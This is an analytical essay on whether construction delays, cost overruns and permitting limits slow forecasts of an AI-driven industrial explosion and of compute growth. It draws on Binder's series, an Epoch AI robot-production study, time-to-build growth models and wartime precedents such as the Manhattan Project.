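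If robots and computers replaced workers but production methods stayed as they were in 2017, output would double about once a year. Binder puts the doubling time at well under two years with construction delays included, and at 20 months if the economy reinvests only half of its output. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the growth rate, because they are a small part of what the economy has to build.

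The first part of the series uses separate delays for buildings and equipment. It puts the best current construction time for a large industrial site at six months, citing the 168 days Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory, although most factories take one to two years. Robots working around the clock might cut construction time to three to six months. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders add materials throughout the project. Steel in the foundations may sit unused for six months, while the last machine installed becomes useful almost immediately.

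The third part gives each industry its own delays for building, starting up, making goods and shipping them. Its main scenario removes all regulatory and administrative time and assumes physical work happens at the fastest speeds yet demonstrated. Start-up in industries such as metals and semiconductors takes about a third as long as it does now. Some physical delays remain, such as the time concrete takes to harden. With these delays and the 2017 methods, output still doubles in about a year. The series then lets the economy change its methods, for example by dropping office buildings and using cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and reaches doubling times of four to eight months. Delays matter more at that speed, because the economy could have grown a great deal while a half-built factory stood idle.

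Binder's series leaves out queues. It counts a power transformer as three months of work, although American buyers of large transformers were waiting 128 weeks or more in 2025. Adding the wait would count the same shortage twice, because queues form when factories can't keep up with orders, and the calculation already requires the economy to build enough transformer factories. This reasoning holds for an economy that has grown in balance for years, but during the first few years of a boom, queues would cause delays that the calculation omits.

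The fastest demonstrated speeds are actual results, so they don't contain a planner's optimism, but they are a selective sample because they come from the best of many projects. They also depend on which stages are counted. The 168 days for Tesla's factory cover only construction. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI study, reports that the same factory took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, almost half as long again. An automated economy would also have to match these records at thousands of sites at once, including sites with bad soil or no power line. Robots might match or even beat them, but no one has evidence of that yet.

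Other figures in the third part are even less certain. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied the limits on how far each kind of equipment could become cheaper and less durable, without measurements to support them. Binder calls the individual figures ballpark estimates and is most confident about removing offices and other things that only human workers need.

### How long the first doubling takes

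The economy would also have to reorganize before it could double every year, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation, which is slow to expand because power plants need so much capital, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Those first years depend heavily on construction. In the second part of the series, electricity generation doubles in 2.4 years if new factories and power plants open as soon as their owners pay for them. It takes 4.1 years with an average delay of half a year, and 5.6 years with a delay of one year. By the series' reasoning, a factory that takes two years to build has an effective delay of about one year. So if equipment took as long as buildings, ordinary Western construction times would more than double the 2.4 years. The wait would still be years rather than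 decades, which supports Binder's broader argument that growth could still be extraordinarily fast.

Readers of the series raised the harder case of the most advanced chips. One thought that doubling their production every year might be the main bottleneck, though perhaps only after the economy had doubled several times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry more. But an input can be a small share of the cost and still be hard to expand. The transition model has only 71 industries, and Binder accepted that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger ones. Fabs take three to five years to reach full output, so this objection deserves a separate calculation. Another reader pointed out that four hours of battery storage isn't enough for reliable solar power. Binder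 agreed and now puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years.

The summary of Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the series, which excludes all regulatory time from its delays. The claim could be true of rules that raise production costs without slowing production, but permits have delayed Oracle's campus in New Mexico by years. Binder also argues that regulation is unlikely to stop an industrial explosion everywhere, because any country that allowed it would become much richer than the others. That is a reason to expect growth somewhere, but it doesn't show how soon.

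### Robot factories with human managers

Denain and Rivière ask the narrower question of how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that money is no constraint and that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots.

New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, and six to nine at best. In most Western countries they take two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take only six to ten months. The three to six months in Binder's series is about four to eight times as fast as a new factory in the West, but not far from the best Chinese results.

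Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. To make 10 million a year, they would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and roughly 40,000 construction workers. The supply of components could be a tighter limit. Robot joints use reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. If robot makers bought the entire current supply of the scarcest types, they would have enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

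Denain and Rivière also took an outside view, using cases in which war suddenly increased demand. In the most comparable ones, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level. During the Second World War, for example, the yearly growth factor of American fighter production rose from 1.25 to 2.8. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took the United States four years, even with wartime urgency and government money. These cases suggest that the kind of race Kokotajlo expects could greatly speed up production without eliminating the initial delay.

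One forecast is that if demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, production could reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 without much difficulty, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Building capacity would take up much of 2028. Checking the factories and components lowered the forecast from the 10 to 30 million a year suggested by historical cases alone.

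These results are closer to Binder's than the different assumptions suggest. In the transition model, the world has about 20 million robots after four years if machines run around the clock. If production reached 7.5 million robots a year at the end of the third year and doubled over the fourth, it would add about 11 million robots in that fourth year. The two approaches diverge later, when Binder's robots have built enough factories to bring the number of robots to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Denain and Rivière accept that robots building robots would shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Their study is therefore a good check on the start of an industrial explosion, but it can't rule out the later growth.

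### Is an upper bound a prediction?

Modelers who use record building times have a good defense, because they are working out what is possible. Binder told one reader that the series is about how fast an economy could grow if its equipment were chosen for growth, rather than how fast today's economy will grow. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI calls for more of this exploratory engineering, which studies designs that no one has built, and says Binder's work on a minimal solar power system is the only public example it knows of that explicitly assumes abundant AI. Such work can refute the claim that physical limits make fast growth impossible, even though many railways have been finished late.

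The defense that the growth rate is only a limit works better for Binder's calculation than for the essay's title, which says AGI "will" set off an industrial explosion. The rate also isn't a strict upper bound on growth. It assumes the greatest possible reinvestment, which makes it too high as a forecast, but it also assumes no new technology, which could make it too low. Binder thinks the true rate would probably be higher, and anyone who believes that has to defend the building times as realistic rather than just as a limit.

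Vasco Grilo made a similar objection when sharing the interview by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. To estimate that likelihood, a forecaster needs probabilities that AI will automate nearly all labor and that governments and owners will choose rapid growth, as well as a realistic range of building times.

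Binder argues that delays from slow adoption matter little because no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few more years are small compared with that uncertainty. This is fair if the question is whether an explosion will happen at all. But the same essay warns that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, so a few years of construction delay could decide the outcome for a government worried about a rival.

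The table lists the models from least to most exposed. A model's exposure is how far off a forecast would be if the forecaster took the model's building times as typical and they turned out to be too short.

| Model | How long building takes | Where the figure comes from | Kind of claim | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-driven takeoff | Little new building needed | Existing chips and those due soon | Forecast (AI Futures Project) | Low |
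| Davidson, 2023 | No separate building time | Assumed growth in spending | Best guess within a simplified framework | Low to moderate |
| GATE | Two years, charged as a higher price | 635 past chip factories; the cost exponent is a choice | Conditional result | Moderate: no waiting, but a heavy cost penalty |
| Denain and Rivière | 6–9 months in China, two years or more in the West | Recent factories, at the fast end for China | Conditional estimate with human management | Moderate |
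| Forethought | One to two years, less than one at best | Rough judgment | Tentative conditional estimate | High |
| Binder | Three to six months for large factories | Fastest known cases, without regulatory time | Maximum rate with known methods, which the essay treats as a likely outcome | None as a limit, high as a forecast |
| AI 2027's robot economy | Short enough for a rapid transformation | Judgment about an international race | Forecast | High |

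## Adjusting a takeoff forecast for construction overruns

Overruns can add a one-time delay to a takeoff forecast, or they can slow growth throughout the forecast period. Which effect occurs depends mainly on whether each new project has to wait for the previous one.

### Delays that do not slow growth

In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If every data center opens six months later than a forecaster assumed, capacity on any date is what the forecaster expected for six months earlier. At that growth rate, it is lower than forecast by a factor of 2.2^0.5, or 1.48, which is a shortfall of about a third. The shortfall stays at about a third over time, and every milestone comes six months late.

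A cost overrun on a fixed budget has a similar effect. If data centers cost 50% more than planned, the same money buys two-thirds of the capacity. The time needed to make up the difference is the logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the logarithm of the growth factor:

ln 1.5 / ln 2.2 = 0.51 years

Even an overrun as large as the average for nuclear plants, 2.2 times the estimate, would cost only one year at this rate of growth. (Only new capacity costs more, so the full shortfall takes a few years to appear.)

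| Overrun | Capacity compared with forecast, growth of 2.2 times a year | Delay | Capacity compared with forecast, growth of 4 times a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month slip | 67% | 6 months | 50% | 6 months |
| 50% higher cost | 67% | 6 months | 67% | 3.5 months |
| Both | 45% | 12 months | 33% | 9.5 months |

A 50% overrun probably overstates the risk for a whole data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center. If the servers cost what the supplier quoted and everything else runs 50% over, the total rises by 20%, which causes a delay of less than three months at 2.2-fold annual growth.

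An overrun ratio applies only to the construction time in a forecast, not to the whole forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects some milestone in ten years, and data centers run 34% late, as Ansar reported. On a two-year building time, 34% is about eight months, so the milestone moves back eight months. Multiplying ten years by 1.34 would move it back 3.4 years, which would be right only if the ten years consisted of five two-year projects, each of which had to wait for the previous one to finish.

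### Lead times that lengthen with scale

Epoch AI argues that AI companies will increasingly have to build in this sequential way. It estimates that lead time is almost zero for a company that rents less than $30 million of computing power, and four or five years for one that needs $300 billion of it, which would require new chip factories. The second amount is 10,000 times the first, so lead time grows by roughly one year for each tenfold increase.

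OpenAI's stock was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and, growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI's correction for lead times moves that date to around 2035. This is surprisingly late, because a trillion dollars is only 1.8 factors of ten above $15 billion, and adding one year per factor of ten gives about 2032.

The extra three years come from letting the delays accumulate. Epoch AI describes its adjustment only in words, but a simple calculation gives the same date. In this calculation, the growth comes in yearly steps of 2.2 times, and the company starts each step only after the last one has opened. Each step adds 0.34 years to the lead time, since log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34. The extra waits for the first five steps are 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years. Together they add 5.1 years, whereas simple addition counts only the longest wait. Five steps bring the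 stock to about $770 billion, which is close enough to a trillion for this purpose.

Growth slows in both calculations. With simple addition, each tenfold increase takes 3.9 years instead of 2.9, so the stock grows by a factor of 1.8 a year indefinitely. When the delays accumulate, growth starts at a factor of 1.8 a year and falls to 1.3 by the fifth step.

Near the end of the same article, Epoch AI writes as if its central estimate were eight months per tenfold increase rather than a year, and says four months is plausible. The table shows how much this matters.

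| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster, delay counted once | Trillion-dollar cluster, delays accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2031 | 2033 |
| 12 months | 2032 | 2035 |

Whether delays accumulate depends on whether investors wait to see if one expansion makes money before funding the next. Epoch AI expects them to wait, because a mistake at this scale would be very expensive. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. But investors don't always wait. Buyers have reserved gas turbines for 2031 without knowing how the data centers now under construction will do. A company that foresees a longer lead time can order earlier and avoid even the 1.8-year delay. Epoch AI also accepts that better benchmarks could let investors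 judge a model's value before its release.

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year through 2025, after allowing for more efficient chips. In November 2026 it reported that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Epoch AI also reports that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's stock of compute grew threefold a year from $15 billion, it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2029, before any correction for overruns.

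Data center building times have also been shorter than the lead-time argument might suggest. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. These figures don't cover new chip factories, which have the longest lead times.

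The leading AI companies have put off that problem by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A slowdown around 2030 is therefore still plausible, even though the projection has so far been too pessimistic.

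### From less computing power to later capabilities

A delay in computing power may delay AI capabilities by a different amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the relationship using the "time horizon" that the testing organization METR measures. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

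In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too, so a shortage slows both. If the past relationship continues, then

future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon / past growth of compute)

where growth means the continuous rate. If compute growth halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. A 32-fold increase then takes almost six years instead of three. A constant six-month slip would delay the same increase by only six months.

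Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. The model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after growth slows.

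The evidence for the model is suggestive. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each set of results. However, the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample. A larger limitation is the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the delays of four and seven years apply only if no such explosion happens first.

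### Growth with a construction lag

In an economy of robots and factories that build more robots and factories, every project depends on the output of earlier ones, so even a constant delay slows growth. Economists call models with this kind of delay "time-to-build" models. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a version in which output depends on the capital that existed a fixed period earlier.

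Let K(t) be the stock of machines at time t, and let r be the rate at which it would grow if new machines started working immediately. With a lag of L years, the machines that start working today come from the output of L years ago:

dK/dt = r·K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at rate g, then K(t) is proportional to exp(gt). Substituting this and dividing both sides by exp(gt) gives

g = r·exp(−g·L)

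The factor exp(−g·L) is there because the economy keeps growing while a factory is under construction, so the factory is a smaller addition relative to the whole by the time it opens. The equation has no simple solution, but g can be found by trial and error. For r = 1 and L = 1, g is 0.567, since exp(−0.567) = 0.567.

| Lag in years (r = 1) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years | Growth over ten years |
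|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 22,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1,100-fold |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 290-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 1.43 | 130-fold |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.63 | 71-fold |

By Binder's reasoning, a factory that takes two years to build has an effective lag of about one year. If it takes 50% longer than planned, the lag becomes 1.5 years and the doubling time rises 17%, from 1.22 to 1.43 years. After ten years, the economy would be less than half the size the planner expected.

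Cost overruns do more harm here than to a company whose budget grows at a fixed rate, because they permanently slow growth. If every factory needs 50% more materials and machinery than planned, r falls from 1 to 0.67, and with a lag of one year, the doubling time rises to 1.60 years. A forecaster should make this correction only if r was estimated from plans. Binder's growth estimate doesn't need it, because it is based on the capital that industries have actually needed, which already includes past overruns.

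The first part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed calculation with separate lags for buildings and equipment. The growth rate is 0.79 a year with no lags, 0.68 if buildings have an effective lag of half a year, and 0.60 if that lag is a full year. A 100% overrun on buildings would therefore lengthen the doubling time from 1.02 to 1.16 years. The effect is smaller than in the simple equation because buildings are only about half of what a fast-growing economy needs.

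Construction time matters more as the economy gets more productive. If r rises from 1 to 10 but the lag stays at one year, the economy doubles only about three times as fast. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) similarly concludes that when technologies such as power plants take long enough to build, construction time limits growth more than reinvestment of income does.

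Real projects don't all take the same time. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models delays that vary, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If the average delay is one year and r is 1, the growth rate is 0.62, slightly higher than the 0.57 for a fixed lag of one year. Projects that finish early have time to contribute to further growth, which partly makes up for the late ones. This holds only if a factory that finishes early can be used right away, without waiting for a late power plant, for example.

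The paper concludes that delays are safe to ignore because the uncertainty about productivity and saving is larger. That is reasonable for judging whether output could grow by more than 30% a year, but less reasonable for predicting dates. Two economies that start out equal and grow continuously at annual rates of 0.62 and 1 differ in size by a factor of about 45 after ten years.

### Which delays automation could remove

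Past overruns happened in projects that people planned and built. If AI plans a factory and robots build it, some causes of delay could disappear, but others have little to do with who does the work. Believing that the new project is unprecedented is not enough reason to dismiss the record of past overruns, since Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that managers often mistakenly believe this.

AI is most likely to reduce overruns caused by design errors. It could check every drawing against the others, catch omissions such as a missing ventilation shaft, and compare the estimate with thousands of finished projects. Someone would still have to drill to find out what was underground. More accurate estimates would also reduce the selection effect. Choosing the lowest of ten honest estimates produces an average overrun of about 45% when their standard error is 20%, but about 8% when it is 5%.

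Better planning would not remove the motive for deception. A developer competing for investment can ask an AI system for the lowest defensible estimate, just as it can ask a consultant, and the AI may see only the information the developer provides. Having investors use AI to check the figures might help more than giving it to the planners.

Automation could eventually end labor shortages, such as the lack of equipment installers that TSMC blamed for its delay in Arizona, and it may not require robots at first. Forethought suggests that workers could wear cameras and microphones while AI instructed them and coordinated the site. Its estimate of a tenfold increase in physical output combines a doubling from better work, a tripling from better-run organizations and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. These are rough guesses based partly on differences between average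 and top performers, and it isn't clear that an entire industry could match its best firms.

Labor shortages could also worsen before they ease. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for construction workers and machinery in the first years of an industrial explosion, when few robots exist. Prices of physical goods would rise. Forecasts of when the explosion will start depend on these same early years.

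Permits are harder to automate. AI can write an application in a day, but it can't shorten a public comment period that the law sets at 60 days. American federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI. Companies can reduce the delay by applying before they have the money to build, and governments can change the rules, perhaps for fear of falling behind rival countries. But courts, local officials and neighbors can still resist a government that wants faster growth.

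Local opposition might even increase. People who object to one data center would probably object more to twenty, especially if the robots building them had taken local jobs. Cheap construction could help developers pay for quieter equipment or more distant sites, but it wouldn't win over people who didn't want the project at all.

Binder argues that people freed from other work can do the tasks that AI can't. If humans must still perform one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Reassigning people can relieve a shortage of labor, but even 20 times as many lawyers would not shorten a fixed wait such as a 60-day comment period.

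Faults in first-of-a-kind plants will probably persist too. Simulation can find the faults that engineers know how to model, but some faults appear only when the plant starts running. An automated economy that built the same factory a thousand times would have this problem mainly with the first few, and would soon have an excellent reference class for forecasting the rest. If it redesigned the factory after every doubling to use new technology, it would keep building first-of-a-kind plants.

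Developers also keep competing for funds and materials as long as there are more projects than the economy can build at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading companies. That could change if annual spending had to keep doubling from a trillion dollars. Even if money were plentiful, developers would compete for the same transformers and turbines, and would have a reason to promise early dates to get them.

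Faster construction can increase a project's percentage overrun. Suppose a project is planned to take 12 months for permits and 12 for construction, and the permits take six months longer than expected. The project then takes 25% longer than its 24-month plan. If robots cut construction to three months, the plan is 15 months and the same delay is a 40% overrun, even though the project finishes nine months sooner than it would have without robots. A forecaster should therefore adjust the permit and construction estimates separately, using past delays in months for the permits, instead of applying one historical percentage to the whole project.

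### Wartime production

Governments might treat AI as an emergency, which is another reason to discount the record of overruns. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten lead times. During the Second World War, US shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about eight months for the first one to about six weeks on average. They built more than 2,700 ships to nearly the same design, so the speedup owed as much to repetition as to urgency. Quality also suffered, with many hulls cracking and a few ships breaking in two.

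Another urgent project was slower to produce results. Ford promised that its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, would make one aircraft an hour. Construction began in 1941, but the plant didn't reach that rate until 1944.

Much of the wartime increase came from using existing factories differently. Carmakers, for example, stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and switched to military goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that running all of today's factories around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, would raise the maximum growth rate from 0.56 to 0.79 a year, before accounting for any construction lag. This large gain comes from existing factories, so it isn't evidence that new ones would open faster. Advanced chip factories already run day and night, so they would gain little from extra shifts.

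The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best evidence that urgency can speed up a megaproject. President Roosevelt approved the plan for full-scale production in December 1942, and the first test took place in July 1945. The plan listed about $500 million in costs, and the project cost about $2 billion. The scope grew and prices rose, so the fourfold increase isn't strictly a cost overrun by the usual definition, but the original budget was still a poor forecast of the final cost.

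The project was fast partly because the government paid for several approaches at once, without knowing which would work. It funded three ways of enriching uranium on a large scale, as well as reactors to make plutonium, and dropped a fourth enrichment method, the centrifuge, before building a plant. Several things went badly wrong:

- The magnets in the first electromagnetic enrichment plant short-circuited in 1943, and the manufacturer had to rebuild them.
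- Engineers struggled for years to make a usable barrier for the gaseous diffusion plant.
- In 1944 scientists had to abandon their original design for a plutonium bomb, because plutonium from reactors would have detonated too early.
- The first full-scale plutonium reactor shut itself down soon after starting, because a fission product was absorbing neutrons. It recovered only because engineers had included room for extra fuel.

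Spare capacity and parallel approaches limited the delay from these first-of-a-kind faults, but urgency didn't prevent the faults. The project also missed the deadline that had motivated it. Its founders wanted a bomb before Germany had one, but Germany had no bomb program close to success and surrendered two months before the first test.

A single project can also be given priority in a way that a whole industry cannot. When copper was scarce, the US Treasury lent the Manhattan Project more than 14,000 tons of silver to use in its magnets instead. If every data center, chip factory and power plant had top priority, they would still compete with one another.

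Binder recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an adviser to President Truman, said the atomic bomb would never go off. The story is a fair warning against dismissing something physically possible, but it is weak evidence about construction times, and people retell it because the bomb worked. Germany and Japan also had wartime nuclear programs, but neither produced a bomb. Few people remember Canol, a US Army project to supply Alaska with oil from northern Canada. It cost about $134 million and shut down in 1945, about a year after oil began to flow.

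Suppose that half of all emergency projects take half as long as normal and the other half take 50% longer. On average, urgency then has no effect on construction time, but someone who remembers only the successes will conclude that it halves it. Generalizing from xAI's Colossus, which was built in 122 days, could mislead in the same way. A fair test would start from a list, compiled before anyone knew the results, of projects that governments declared urgent, and compare their promised completion dates with the actual ones.

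Paying for speed makes sense when one late part delays something much more valuable, such as a finished data center waiting for turbines. But it can slow growth when an entire economy is reproducing itself. With r at 1 and a lag of one year, such an economy doubles every 1.22 years. If a crash program halves the lag but makes every factory cost 50% more, the doubling time rises to 1.35 years. In this example, halving the lag speeds up growth only if it raises costs by less than about a third.
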